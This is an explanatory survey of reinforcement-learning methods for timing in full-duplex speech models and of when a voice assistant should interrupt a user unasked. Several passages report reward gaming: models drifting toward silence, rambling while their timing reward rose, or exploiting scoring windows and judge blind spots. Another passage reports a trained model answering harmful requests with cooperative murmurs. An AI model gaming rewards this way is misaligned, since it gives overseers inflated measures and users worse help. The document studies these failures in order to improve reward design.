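| Turn-taking | One person finished and the other replied | Starting a reply soon after the user finishes |
| Backchannel | One person talked and the other made only short sounds | Making short sounds when the human listener did, and no long ones |
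| User interruption | One person broke into the other's reply, and the other then responded | Starting a new reply soon after the interrupting remark ends |

The backchannel reward is an F1 score, which balances finding the right moments against adding wrong ones. If h is the number of murmurs close to a human one, f the number of murmurs and longer utterances that match nothing, and m the number of human murmurs the model missed, then

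F1 = 2h / (2h + f + m)

Suppose the human listener murmured four times. A model that matches two of these murmurs and adds one that the listener didn't make scores 4/7, or 0.57. A model that murmurs 16 times scores only 0.40, even if it happens to match all four, and a silent model scores 0.

The model produces several completions of each clip, and training compares them with each other. If a completion earns reward r, its *advantage* is

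advantage = (r − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) makes completions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while a separate penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Each completion is compared with others for the same clip, so a hard clip doesn't count against the model. If every completion gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that clip.

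A reward for speed alone would also reward fast replies that make no sense. For the turn-taking and interruption clips, Ohashi and colleagues therefore transcribed both sides of the conversation and had a language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, rate each reply on a three-point scale for relevance and naturalness. They calculated separate advantages for timing and content and added them with equal weight. They did not use a language model to rate replies in the pause and backchannel clips.

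### How well the rewards worked

The table shows Ohashi and colleagues' results for Moshi on Full-Duplex-Bench, before training and after training on each collection.

| Measure | Original | With Fisher | With Seamless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over during a synthetic pause (lower is better) | 44.5% | 22.6% | 30.7% |
| Takes over during a natural pause (lower is better) | 52.8% | 41.7% | 46.3% |
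| Takes over when it should only murmur (lower is better) | 25.5% | 9.1% | 14.5% |
| Replies after a finished turn (higher is better) | 73.9% | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| Delay after a user's interruption | 1.38 s | 0.46 s | 0.41 s |
| Quality of the reply to an interruption, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.58 | 3.63 |

The model became better at both waiting through pauses and replying to finished turns, which changing a time limit can't achieve. Training on Fisher also had the opposite effect on how the model handled pauses from the one it had on Diffuplex. A further experiment by Ohashi and colleagues probably explains why. When they left out the pause clips, the Fisher-trained model took over in 74 percent of natural pauses and replied to finished turns after only 0.05 seconds, compared with 29 percent and 0.30 seconds when they left out the turn-taking clips instead. The same calls can apparently make a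 model more likely to interrupt or more likely to wait, depending on what training rewards.

Leaving out the language-model judge hurt performance the most overall. The quality score for replies to interruptions fell from 3.58 to 3.05, and even the takeover rate during natural pauses rose from 42 to 48 percent.

The reward functions closely match the benchmark's measures, so a model could score higher on the benchmark without getting better at turn-taking in general. To check for this, Ohashi and colleagues also had the trained models hold live conversations with OpenAI's GPT-Realtime. An AI judge rated most of the trained models higher for turn-taking than the originals. No people took part in the evaluation.

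The starting figure of 44.5 percent is far lower than the 98 percent of pauses in which Moshi took over in the results that Chen, Yang and colleagues collected for their turn-end module. The difference comes mostly from how the test begins. Moshi tends to open a conversation with a greeting, which can overlap with a recording that starts immediately. Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *ASPIRin* that adding three seconds of silence before each recording cut Moshi's takeover rate during synthetic pauses from 98.5 to 46.7 percent, without any training. That drop is more than twice the improvement that Ohashi and colleagues got from reinforcement learning, for which they added silence in the same way. The 98 percent result was therefore mainly caused by Moshi's greeting overlapping with the recording, and is much weaker evidence than it appears that Moshi couldn't recognise a pause.

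A later test casts some doubt on this improvement. In *HiPLEX*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2026) downloaded the Seamless-trained Moshi and ran it through the benchmark without altering the silence in the recordings. It took over in every synthetic pause, compared with the 30.7 percent that Ohashi and colleagues reported. Jung and colleagues' own trained versions of Moshi also scored 100 percent, so this measure may not have worked in their setup. But the downloaded model was no better on natural pauses, taking over in 59.7 percent of them, against 57.9 percent for the original Moshi. It did keep its gains in replying to finished turns and in not talking over the user at moments for a backchannel. Reinforcement learning can probably improve a model's timing, but the gain in patience may depend on a three-second wait at the start of the conversation, which users don't leave in practice.

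### Scoring two replies to the same mistake

Suppose a turn-taking clip ends when the user with the painkillers says "...and I can have six a day." The model produces two completions. The first is "Great, that sounds like a plan!" after 0.4 seconds. The second is "The label said three a day, not six" after 3 seconds.

With only two completions in a group, the better one always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference. The timing reward depends on the delay, so the first completion gets +1 and the second −1. The result then depends on the judge:

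| | "Great, that sounds like a plan!" | "The label said three a day, not six" |
|---|---|---|
| Timing advantage | +1 | −1 |
| Total if the judge rates both equally | +1 | −1 |
| Total if the judge prefers the correction | 0 | 0 |

A judge scoring relevance and naturalness could give both replies full marks, since approval is a natural answer to someone describing a plan. Training would then make the model more likely to approve an overdose, because the approval comes sooner. If the judge prefers the correction, that preference only offsets the correction's delay, and the model learns nothing from the clip. In larger groups of replies, the size of each difference matters, so a correction that comes almost as fast as the approval would do better, but one that requires some thought still starts at a disadvantage.

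The rewards are even less favourable to a warning in the middle of the user's turn. Suppose the same sentence appears in a pause clip, where the user stops for breath after "day" and then goes on to plan tomorrow. The model produces four completions, three of them silent and one that interrupts for two seconds with "Wait, the label said three." If two seconds is over the limit, each silent completion gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the warning gets −1.73. A remark about the weather of the same length would also have received −1.73, because the pause reward doesn't depend on what the model says. A half-second "Six?" might be short enough to escape the penalty, but nothing would reward the warning either.

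This penalty makes sense for most pauses, in which the user just wants to finish, but none of the four rewards encourages the model to correct a falsehood or warn of danger. The training clips have the same gap. In the interruption clips, the user always interrupts the model. A moment when a human listener broke in to warn somebody can't become a pause clip, because pause clips require the listener to have said nothing. The model therefore gets no practice at interrupting. Ohashi and colleagues say that their method could take further rewards, so developers could fill this gap. Tests like *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026) are needed to show whether models trained this way in fact stay silent about hazards.

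Training a model on timing can also weaken safety more directly. After training on Fisher, PersonaPlex did slightly worse on the benchmark's safety tasks, which test whether a model refuses or redirects harmful requests. In one example, the original model failed to refuse but held a structured conversation, while the trained model answered with fragments such as "Yeah" and cooperative murmurs. Ohashi and colleagues attribute the decline to the friendly style of the Fisher calls, and training PersonaPlex on Seamless didn't have the same effect. Because cooperative murmurs can pass for agreement, models that learn to make them also need to learn when to avoid them.

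### Keeping timing apart from wording

Hsiao and colleagues showed how badly a timing reward can go wrong without a judge. They scored whole conversations with the product of two fractions:

reward = (share of the model's utterances that overlap the user by at most 1 second) × (share that start within 1 second of the end of the user's last utterance)

Training Moshi on this with ordinary GRPO raised the total reward, but the first fraction fell. The model's takeover rate during natural pauses rose from 49.5 to 70.4 percent. It also began to ramble. When asked to talk about exercise routines, it told a story about a friend's dog, with "you know" in almost every phrase.

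The formula explains some of this. Suppose the user pauses for 1.5 seconds after "the next one at", and the detector treats this as the end of an utterance. The model starts 0.4 seconds into the pause and talks for two seconds, so it overlaps the user's next words by 0.9 seconds. Both fractions count the model's utterance as a success, even though it interrupted the user. Waiting quietly would not have scored higher. Averaging over utterances also lets brief utterances offset a long interruption. One long interruption on its own gives a first fraction of 0, but adding nine brief, harmless utterances raises it to 0.9.

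ASPIRin, Hsiao and colleagues' alternative, keeps the same reward but groups all text tokens into two actions, speaking and staying silent, and applies the reward only to the choice between them. Rewarding a well-timed "you know" therefore doesn't make those words more likely. The share of repeated word pairs fell to 5.4 percent, from 11.7 percent with ordinary GRPO, and the quality of replies to interruptions stayed close to the original Moshi's. Timing hardly improved over the original model. The takeover rate during natural pauses was 48.6 percent instead of 49.5, and the model replied to 76.5 percent of finished turns instead of 74.8, so ASPIRin mostly prevents training from damaging the model's language. It also can't distinguish a murmur from a full reply, since both count as speaking, and Hsiao and colleagues suggest adding a separate action for backchannels.

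Li and colleagues' method, DuplexPO, leaves all the tokens in play but trains the model only in short windows around moments when the human in the recording spoke. Within a window, the reward for starting a turn is

exp(−t² / 2σ²)

where t is how many seconds too early or too late the model starts, compared with the human, and σ sets how much error the reward tolerates. A perfect match scores 1, and the score approaches 0 as the error grows. The reward also has a part for backchannels, a penalty for talking on after the user interrupts, and a penalty for a list of unwanted patterns. No part of it considers meaning.

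Li and colleagues report much larger gains than Hsiao and colleagues. In the test with hesitant speakers, the delay before a reply fell from 7.3 to 0.24 seconds, and the share of the model's starts that interrupted the user fell from 8 to 5 percent. The model's scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning rose slightly. Gemini 3.0 Pro compared written timelines of conversations and chose the new timing in 77 percent of the Fisher comparisons, which is weaker evidence than the preferences of people who had talked to the model.

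A model could exploit this reward by talking through the entire window. It would get full marks for backchannelling, because that part of the reward is based on the model's best-placed moment of speech. Only the penalty for unwanted patterns can discourage this, and it covers only the patterns that the researchers listed. The method also assumes that a particular person spoke at the right moment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that another person might have waited longer, and that good timing varies between languages and settings.

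HiPLEX tries to improve timing and wording together, using a separate training signal for each. It treats each step as two choices, first whether the model produces a word and then which word. If the model assigns a 60 percent probability to producing no word and 40 percent to all possible words combined, the timing reward can change that split, while a language-model judge's rating affects the choice among the words. Both choices still come from the same network, so training one can disturb the other.

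Jung and colleagues also changed which moments take the blame. Suppose the user finishes at 5 seconds and the model replies at 8. Ordinary GRPO applies the resulting bad score to the whole completion, including the moment when the model finally spoke, so it may learn to speak less. HiPLEX penalises only the three seconds of waiting. One of its timing rewards for a reply that comes d seconds after the user finishes is

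exp(−d² / 1.28) + 0.3 × exp(−d / 4)

An immediate reply scores 1.30, one after 0.4 seconds scores 1.15, one after 3 seconds scores 0.14, and no reply scores −0.5. The second term makes even a very late answer score higher than none, which leaves some room for a reply that takes thought.

Moshi had a takeover rate of 31 percent during natural pauses when trained with HiPLEX, compared with 45 percent when trained with Jung and colleagues' own version of Ohashi and colleagues' method. It also replied faster after interruptions. With PersonaPlex, HiPLEX reduced the takeover rate from 44 to 22 percent, but the model also replied to fewer finished turns, down from 88 to 71 percent.

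Experiments by Jung and colleagues also suggest that a timing reward cannot safely ignore content. When they removed the language-model judge from HiPLEX, the quality of its replies to interruptions fell from 4.08 to 2.33 out of 5. Li and colleagues saw no such loss of quality, perhaps because they started from a different model or trained only in short windows. Until someone compares the two methods on the same model, including a judge of content seems a sensible precaution.

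A model can also game these rewards by staying silent. When Jung and colleagues applied their timing rewards to randomly chosen moments, Moshi took over in only 2.8 percent of natural pauses, but it also replied to just 6.7 percent of finished turns. Even with the proper method, PersonaPlex drifted towards silence until the researchers increased the weight of the rewards for starting to speak.

### Learning what to reward

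All these reward functions depend on hand-written rules, and each new behaviour needs another rule. *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to judge the assistant. The model processes the audio from both sides of a conversation and writes separate analyses of what the assistant said and when it spoke. It then gives a single score of 1 if both were acceptable and 0 otherwise.

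The judge started as a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that could understand audio but was poor at recognising overlaps and silences between two speakers. The researchers first taught it to identify who spoke when. They then trained it on written assessments by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and finally used GRPO to reward it for reaching the correct score. Most of the training data was 6,361 synthetic conversations with deliberate errors. Another 389 examples came from real conversations, 289 of them between people and machines.

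This judge should be harder to game than a rule. It would probably reject the story about the friend's dog, however well timed, and because its input includes the words, it can treat a murmur differently from a takeover. But its accuracy falls as the conversations become more realistic. It gave the correct score for 98.5 percent of synthetic conversations like those in its training data, 86.8 percent of real ones between people, and 77.3 percent of real ones between people and machines, compared with 68.2 percent for GPT-4o on that last group. The last group was probably small, since all the accuracies reported for it fit a total of 44 conversations.

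An error rate of 23 percent would be tolerable if the errors were random, but in reinforcement learning a model tries many behaviours and repeats those that score well, so it can learn the particular mistakes that the judge tends to miss. Scoring only 0 or 1 also gives a slightly late reply the same 0 as a dangerous answer. The written analyses contain more detail, but a training method that uses only the score discards it.

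Unlike the rules for pauses, the judge's list of errors allows warnings. Breaking in is an error only if the overlap is neither supportive nor a justified interruption, so an assistant that cut in with "three, not six" could still score 1. But the list has no error for staying silent when an interruption would have been justified. It includes replying late, ignoring the user's interruption, and stopping when the user only murmurs, and an assistant that listened while the user planned a week around six tablets a day would have done none of these. To train a judge to penalize that silence, developers would have to add it to the list and collect conversations in which somebody should have spoken up and didn't.

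## When an assistant should interrupt unasked

Developers can train a model to interrupt more or less often, but they first have to decide when it should. The argument for an unasked interruption has four premises:

1. The user is probably making a mistake.
2. The mistake would do harm.
3. Speaking now would prevent more of that harm than waiting for the turn to end.
4. The difference is worth more than the interruption costs.

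If all four are true, the assistant should interrupt. In the painkiller conversation, they are all true only at certain moments, and a small change in what the user is doing can make any of them false.

### Objections to the premises

The assistant may be wrong. It may have misheard the number, or the user's doctor may have approved a higher dose. The user may also be about to correct the number without help. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech agent that joins meetings, compares what people say with a document they have shared, and corrects them aloud. It speaks only after it has detected the same problem twice and nobody has fixed it. In generated conversations where a speaker made a false claim and corrected it two turns later, the agent stayed silent 97 percent of the time. Without the wait and the check for corrections, it spoke before the speaker's own correction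 80 percent of the time.

Waiting for people to correct themselves helps less when nobody knows the right answer. In live meetings, participants made 32 unplanned errors. Jarvis addressed 19, participants corrected four first, and nine went uncorrected. An assistant that always waited for self-correction would often wait for a correction that never came.

The second premise is false for most mistakes because they do no harm, and some developers don't require harm to justify an interruption. Under the evaluation instructions in *Enabling Proactive Spoken Turns via a Generalized Style-Aware Full-Duplex Framework* (2026), an interruption is acceptable if the user's intent is clear enough for a complete reply, or if a factual or language error needs immediate correction. The first condition would let an assistant cut off anyone whose question it had guessed. *FLUID* (2026) describes a system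 that guides people aloud through practical tasks and corrects only consequential deviations. This standard is better but harder to apply, because the harm in a false belief depends on what the user is about to do with it. Mistaking a death cap for an edible mushroom, for example, is dangerous to someone about to eat it but not to someone looking at a photograph.

Even a harmful mistake can usually wait a few seconds. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) put 41 people in the passenger seat of a simulated self-driving car. In one version of the ride, the car announced every event immediately. In the other, it delayed two messages, about a blocked drop-off point and a later arrival time, by 20 seconds. Passengers rated the delayed messages about one point more appropriate on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference in usefulness. But the researchers had chosen these messages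 because they expected them to still be useful after a delay, and the car announced an emergency vehicle immediately in both versions.

An assistant that waits may also never speak. In the generated conversations, Jarvis should have corrected 720 false claims but stayed silent on 166 of them. In 44 of those cases, it waited for the problem to come up again and never returned to it.

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, had 50 people do short tasks on a computer, such as adding numbers or answering questions about a passage. A second task, such as choosing a title for a news summary, appeared either during the first task or between tasks. When it appeared during the task, people needed 3 to 27 percent more time, made twice as many errors and reported 31 to 106 percent more annoyance than when it appeared between tasks. This is good evidence that the timing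 of an interruption matters, but the second task was unrelated to the first. An assistant's correction concerns what the user is already doing and may save more time than it takes, so these percentages probably overstate the disruption from a useful correction.

### A rule for deciding

The four premises fit into one inequality. The assistant should interrupt if

p × H × (s_now − s_wait) > c

where

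- p is the chance that the user is making a harmful mistake,
- H is how bad the harm would be,
- s_now is the chance of preventing it by speaking now,
- s_wait is the chance of preventing it if the assistant waits for the turn to end, and
- c is the cost of interrupting.

H and c have to use the same unit. If an ordinary interruption costs 5, a harm of 100 is as bad as 20 interruptions. With invented numbers, three cases come out like this:

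| Situation | p | H | s_now | s_wait | Benefit of interrupting | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user lifts two tablets to their mouth while still talking | 0.3 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 21 | 5 |
| The user is planning tomorrow's tablets | 0.3 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 5 |
| The user gives the wrong year in an anecdote | 0.95 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 5 |

Only the first case justifies an interruption. The assistant is far more certain about the error in the anecdote, but its certainty makes no difference because waiting loses nothing. Waiting would also lose nothing if the user needed the right year for a visa form tomorrow. H would be much larger, and the assistant should certainly mention the error, but only after the story.

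The value of s_wait accounts for the chance that users will notice the mistake themselves. It should also account for the chance that the assistant won't get a turn in time, or will have dropped the subject by then.

The rule derives from work at Microsoft in the 1990s on when a computer should announce a new email. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel compared the harm of interrupting the user with the value lost if the user reads the message later. If a message loses 2 units of value for every minute it goes unread, and the user would otherwise open it in ten minutes, an immediate alert saves 20 units. The computer should give the alert if the interruption does less harm than that. Horvitz and his colleagues proposed estimating the harm from the user's calendar, the sounds in the office and the activity on the computer, because an alert that hardly bothers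 someone who is browsing may badly disrupt someone who is writing.

In the same year, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, calculated how sure a program has to be before it acts. The program, LookOut, read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes (the program acts or doesn't, and the user wants the help or doesn't) and found how probable it must be that the user wants help for acting and not acting to be equally good. For the user about to swallow the tablets, this threshold is c divided by H × (s_now − s_wait), which is 5/70, or about 7 percent. The first premise is therefore too strong, because when the harm is serious and imminent, the assistant can be right to interrupt even if the user is probably not mistaken.

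LookOut could also ask the user whether help was welcome. The spoken equivalent is the friend's "Six?" from the earlier example. Suppose this question has a penalty of 2 instead of 5, because it is so short, but improves the chance of preventing the harm by only 0.5 instead of 0.7, because the user may miss the hint. Asking is then better than silence once p exceeds 4 percent, and stating the correction is better than asking once p exceeds 15 percent. Between these thresholds, asking is the best option, and the assistant can help without claiming to know the answer.

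Other researchers have made interruptions less disruptive by changing how the assistant speaks. Chen, Batchelder and colleagues (2025), in *LLAMAPIE*, built an assistant that whispers one to three words through a headset while its wearer talks to someone else. Fifteen people read a text and then answered questions about it in conversation. They answered 37 percent correctly without help and 87 percent with the whispers. They rated the whispers 2.4 out of 5 for disruption, compared with 4.73 for looking things up with GPT-4o during the conversation. Typing a question in front of somebody is unusually disruptive, so the comparison favours the whispers, but it still suggests that two whispered words disrupt a conversation much less than a spoken sentence.

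The assistant can also limit how long it waits before interrupting. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of research on alerts, describes a method called *bounded deferral*, in which the system holds an alert until the user is free or a preset time has passed. A voice assistant could similarly wait for the next possible completion point, up to a limit that depends on the harm. If the user is about to swallow the wrong dose of tablets, the limit is close to zero. FLUID drops a remark if the user has moved on to a different step. This makes sense for coaching, but a wrong dose still matters after the conversation has moved to another subject.

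Another approach bases the decision on the assistant's motivation to speak. In *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people to chat in groups by text and then explain why they had posted or withheld each thought. People mentioned relevance to their own interests and knowledge 77 times and urgency, which included correcting errors, only 14 times. The researchers then built an agent that continually forms thoughts, scores its motivation to express each one, and has a separate threshold for speaking out of turn. The score rises by 2 percent for every step the agent has been silent. That may make the agent a livelier companion in a group text chat, where nobody can talk over anybody else. But silence is a poor reason for a voice assistant to interrupt, because it doesn't make the next remark any more useful to the user.

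### False alarms

An assistant that interrupted every time p was just above the 7 percent threshold would be wrong about 13 times for every real mistake it caught. Each interruption looks worthwhile on its own, but the user hears all 14. Hospital staff who hear repeated alarms that need no action respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as *alarm fatigue*. A user who has heard 13 needless warnings may well talk over the next one, even if it is correct.

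The rule can allow for this. Suppose each false alarm makes the user one percentage point less likely to heed each of the next ten real warnings, and each of those concerns a harm of 100. That adds an expected cost of 10, but only if the alarm is false. The assistant should then interrupt if

70p > 5 + 10 × (1 − p)

which is true when p exceeds about 19 percent. The threshold has more than doubled, though an assistant that is 30 percent sure should still speak up about the tablets. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a gate for deciding when an AI agent should speak, likewise sets its threshold by weighing false alarms, which erode trust, against missed chances to help.

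How much a false alarm reduces trust seems to depend on what it is about. *Pro²Assist* (2026) tested an assistant that guides people through practical tasks. Three of the 20 participants reported needless interruptions but found them acceptable, mainly because they were reminders that came too early. An early reminder at least concerns something the user will need to know. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), a helper commented on players' moves in a game, and four of the ten players complained about its interruptions. They rarely objected to the advice itself, and several of them valued its explanations when they had asked for them. One said that it gave feedback on every update, even unfinished ones. Both samples are tiny.

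A second check before speaking can reduce false alarms. In LlamaPIE, a small model listens continuously for moments when the wearer might need help, and a larger model then decides whether to speak and writes what to whisper. In 100 recorded practice interviews, the small model flagged 222 moments, and the larger one spoke at only 101 of them. The check takes time, so it suits a comment about tomorrow's plans better than an urgent warning about a pill someone is about to take.

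Very large harms cause a different problem. If H is 100,000 for a death, a chance of one in a thousand gives a benefit of 70, and the assistant would have to interrupt people who mention ladders, wine or motorways. No current model can be trusted to tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million, so the answer depends almost entirely on a guess. Developers could require a minimum value of p or limit the number of interruptions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) studies a limit of this kind for AI agents that ask users questions while they work. It also points out that people value their attention differently and that an agent doesn't know in advance how much, which is a good objection to using the same c for everyone. The variation hardly matters in the first tablet example, where interrupting is right for any user whose c is below 21, but it matters a great deal in close cases, and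 people may never agree on those. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), which asked participants in group chats to judge the timing of an AI's contribution, treats their persistent disagreement as real variation instead of error.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats p as independent of the assistant, but correcting people can change how careful they are. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), a study of unrequested AI help, some participants' accounts suggested that they had begun to delay acting in the hope that the system would step in. People may also come to hear silence as approval. Someone whose assistant has caught three wrong doses could reasonably take its silence about the fourth to mean that the dose is right.

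Weighing an interruption's benefits against its drawbacks also ignores rights. If a kitchen speaker corrects a user's dose of antidepressants in front of dinner guests, it may prevent harm but also reveal something the user was entitled to keep private. The rule would justify this if H were large enough, but a tactful person would look for a way to say it privately. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats the user's authorization as a constraint on what an agent may do. Such an assistant would first rule out the interruptions it has no right to make, then weigh the benefits and drawbacks of the rest.

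### Paternalism and permission

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good without their consent. An assistant that interrupts to protect a user puts the user's safety ahead of letting them finish speaking, without being asked to make that judgement. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) adds that AI systems often phrase their output with an authority that hides the subjective judgements behind it. Unasked help can also make people feel less capable, and *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) proposes this threat to the self as a reason people reject such help.

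Still, a warning is a very mild kind of interference. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a passer-by may pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn them and let them choose. An assistant can only warn. The warning interrupts the user for two seconds, and the user still decides whether to take the tablets.

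The rule already partly respects choice, because p is the chance of a *mistake*. A user who reads out a label to follow it and then says "six" has failed at what they were trying to do, and a correction helps them do it. If the user answers, "I know, my doctor said six," p falls sharply and the assistant should let them go on without repeating the warning. Paternalism is a much stronger objection when the assistant decides for itself what counts as harm. If it gives a high H to a cigarette, a divorce or a blunt email, it is applying its own values to someone who may have thought the matter through.

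Most of the objection to interrupting goes away if the user has given permission in advance. Someone who says "stop me if I get this wrong" has agreed to be interrupted and specified which mistakes they care about. The interruption is then what they asked for, even if it annoys them at the time. But a model may not act on the permission it has been given. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* found that giving permission changed little.

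Several kinds of case fall outside any permission:

- **The user never gave one.** This will be true of most people, most of the time. They haven't refused either, and we don't usually need permission to shout at a stranger who is stepping in front of a bus. The assistant can presume consent when the danger is serious and the mistake is plain, but not for a slip of grammar.
- **The permission covers something else.** "Stop me if I get the dose wrong" doesn't authorize comments on the user's diet.
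- **The user changes their mind.** If someone who asked for interruptions later says "let me finish", the later instruction should normally win. The *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (2026) similarly argues that people need ways to correct, suppress or redirect what such systems do. But a gambler may ask for interruptions precisely because they expect to object when the time comes. The assistant should ask such a user at the start which instruction to follow.
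- **Somebody else is in danger.** If the tablets are for a child, stopping the parent isn't paternalism towards the parent, and the parent's permission isn't what justifies it.

The hardest case is a user who has told the assistant never to interrupt. People who say this are probably thinking of pedantic corrections, so the assistant could ask once, beforehand, whether they mean it even in an emergency. If they do, it should respect that, at least while nobody else is at risk, because the instruction would mean little if the assistant could override it whenever it thought it knew better. The assistant could still offer in advance to play a soft tone, which would signal that something is wrong without interrupting them with speech.

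People may also object to an AI doing what they would welcome from a person. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) compares a voice agent with a sighted volunteer who helps a blind person over a video call. It discusses what would follow if the agent, too, said "stop, let me see" unprompted, and gives ethical as well as technical reasons to hesitate. A volunteer helps one person, who can assess their judgement within a minute of talking to them. A single setting in a voice model would control how often millions of people are interrupted, so making the model slightly too eager would do far more harm than one overeager volunteer.

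### Hard cases

**A wrong dose.** The assistant has only the label to go on, and labels don't record what a doctor has advised, so "That's wrong" would claim more than the label supports. "The label you read said three" gives the user the evidence and lets them judge. After their meetings with Jarvis, 21 of the 23 participants preferred having the source of each correction on screen, and naming the source aloud serves some of the same purpose. Dong and colleagues' test of safety interruptions requires the model to identify the specific risk and explain why it is dangerous or what to do instead, so a bare "Wait!" would fail. If the tablets are already at the user's lips, though, "Wait" is probably the best first word, provided that the reason follows immediately.

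**A learner who might catch the error.** A student is solving 3(x + 2) = 21 aloud and says, "So three x plus two is twenty-one." The assistant can identify the error with near certainty. But the student will soon get 19/3, an awkward answer that would make many people check their work, and learning to find such mistakes is part of the lesson. Preventing the mistake may therefore not help the student, and may even do harm. Students in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) were open to unasked help from an AI tutor, but when stuck they preferred hints that let them keep reasoning and rarely wanted the answer. The study recommends that a tutor do more only as the learner seems less able to manage alone.

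However, a misconception can shape everything the student says next. If the student explains that brackets never matter, ten more minutes of algebra will reinforce the idea. The assistant should wait until the end of the problem to mention a slip, but only until the end of the sentence to raise a misconception, perhaps by asking "What does the three multiply?"

Suppose a user dictates an angry email to their manager that ends with "and you can find somebody else to do it". They may regret it tomorrow, or they may have wanted to say it for a year. The assistant has little basis for judging which is more likely, and if it treats anger as a mistake, it is choosing the user's tone for them. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) warns that unasked suggestions shift control from the writer to the system, and recommends offering help with writing only on request.

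The assistant can apply the rule here without a good estimate of p. Nothing happens until the user sends the email, so there is no harm in waiting for the dictation to end. The assistant can then ask, "Send it now, or keep it as a draft?", which it could reasonably ask about any important email. If the user has accidentally addressed the message to the whole company, that is an ordinary mistake, and the assistant should point it out before sending it.

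**A grieving user.** A widow says, "If I'd called the ambulance ten minutes earlier, he'd still be alive." She has already mentioned that the doctors told her nothing would have saved him. Her belief is probably false and is certainly hurting her, so p and H are both high. But a correction is less likely to help if it interrupts her than if it comes a few minutes later, when she has said what she needed to say. If p is 0.9, H is 50, s_now is 0.1 and s_wait is 0.3, the benefit of interrupting is −9, so the assistant shouldn't interrupt even if doing so had no downside of its own. It may be better not to correct her at all, since grieving people often say such things without wanting an answer. If she mentions that she has just taken a handful of his pills, the assistant should speak at once, as it would for any dangerous dose.

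Suppose a driver is talking to the assistant, which estimates a 90 percent chance that they are about to take the wrong exit. The detour would be a harm of 10, and only an immediate warning can prevent it. The expected benefit of the warning is 9, which is more than the usual harm of 5 from interrupting. But the driver is merging across two lanes, and a sudden voice could distract them. If the warning adds a one in 10,000 chance of a fatal crash, and H is 100,000, the expected harm of interrupting rises from 5 to 15, so the assistant should let them take the wrong exit. These numbers are guesses, but Hamid and colleagues cite several studies in which in-car voice systems measurably distracted people. Their own participants were passengers, for whom being startled was less dangerous.

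An assistant with no view of the road can't detect when the driver is merging, so it should rarely interrupt except to warn of danger. Even then, speech may be too slow. If a cyclist is in the car's path, saying "Careful, there's a cyclist on your left" takes about two seconds, in which a car going 50 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres. A sharp warning sound from the car, or its automatic brakes, would help more.

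## Whether current models interrupt when it matters

A rule for interrupting is useful only if a model's decision to speak depends on what the user is saying. This is hard to check in ordinary conversation, because a model that speaks after a dangerous remark may just be reacting to the pause that followed it. In September 2026, Linkai Peng and three colleagues published *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, which reports an experiment that separates the effect of the user's words from the effect of the pause.

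### Changing one sentence at a time

Peng and colleagues wrote 40 English monologues on everyday topics, with a median length of 50 seconds, and used synthetic voices to read them aloud. Each monologue has ten versions that differ only in one key sentence. In a monologue about sleep, the speaker might mention a new pillow in one version and a plan to take sleeping tablets with whisky in another. If a model consistently speaks up more often in the second, the key sentence must be the reason. The speaker keeps talking after the key sentence, so the model has to talk over them or stay quiet. The researchers also cut every gap between words to at most 0.12 seconds, leaving few pauses for a model to react to.

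The researchers tested seven models: Moshi, PersonaPlex, a reward-trained version of each, NVIDIA's VoiceChat, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Raon-SpeechChat. They played every version to each model five times, which gave 200 trials per model for each kind of sentence. Moshi had 400 because they pooled two variants. The table shows how often the two main models started an utterance of at least four words within four seconds of the key sentence.

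| Key sentence | Moshi | PersonaPlex |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral remark | 7% | 10% |
| A question to the model | 15% | 34% |
| The same request as a statement | 17% | 24% |
| A rhetorical question | 10% | 10% |
| The speaker can't recall a word | 8% | 22% |
| A false claim, credited to an authority | 8% | 7% |
| The previous sentence again, word for word | 10% | 14% |
| A dangerous action the speaker is about to take | 10% | 16% |
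| "That's all from me", after which the speaker carries on | 7% | 17% |
| A neutral remark, then 1.5 seconds of silence | 12% | 83% |

PersonaPlex spoke after 83 percent of silences but only 16 percent of hazards. The rate for hazards was 6 points higher than for neutral remarks, a difference of about 12 trials in 200 that could easily be chance. False claims had no clear effect on how often either model spoke. Both spoke more often after questions addressed to them but not after rhetorical questions, so they seem to respond to being addressed and not just to the form of a question.

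The other models failed in two different ways. MiniCPM-o and VoiceChat almost never spoke while the user was talking, whatever the user said, though MiniCPM-o spoke after 98 percent of the silences. Raon-SpeechChat talked nearly all the time and was no more likely to speak after a hazard than after a neutral remark (42 percent for each).

Some of this silence may be reasonable. People usually wait for the end of a turn before correcting a false claim, and Peng and colleagues did not compare the models with human listeners. The four-word minimum also excludes a quick "Six?" or "Wait!", which can be the best way to interrupt. But the measure also counts any remark of four words or more, even one that ignores the danger.

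### Adding pauses and permission

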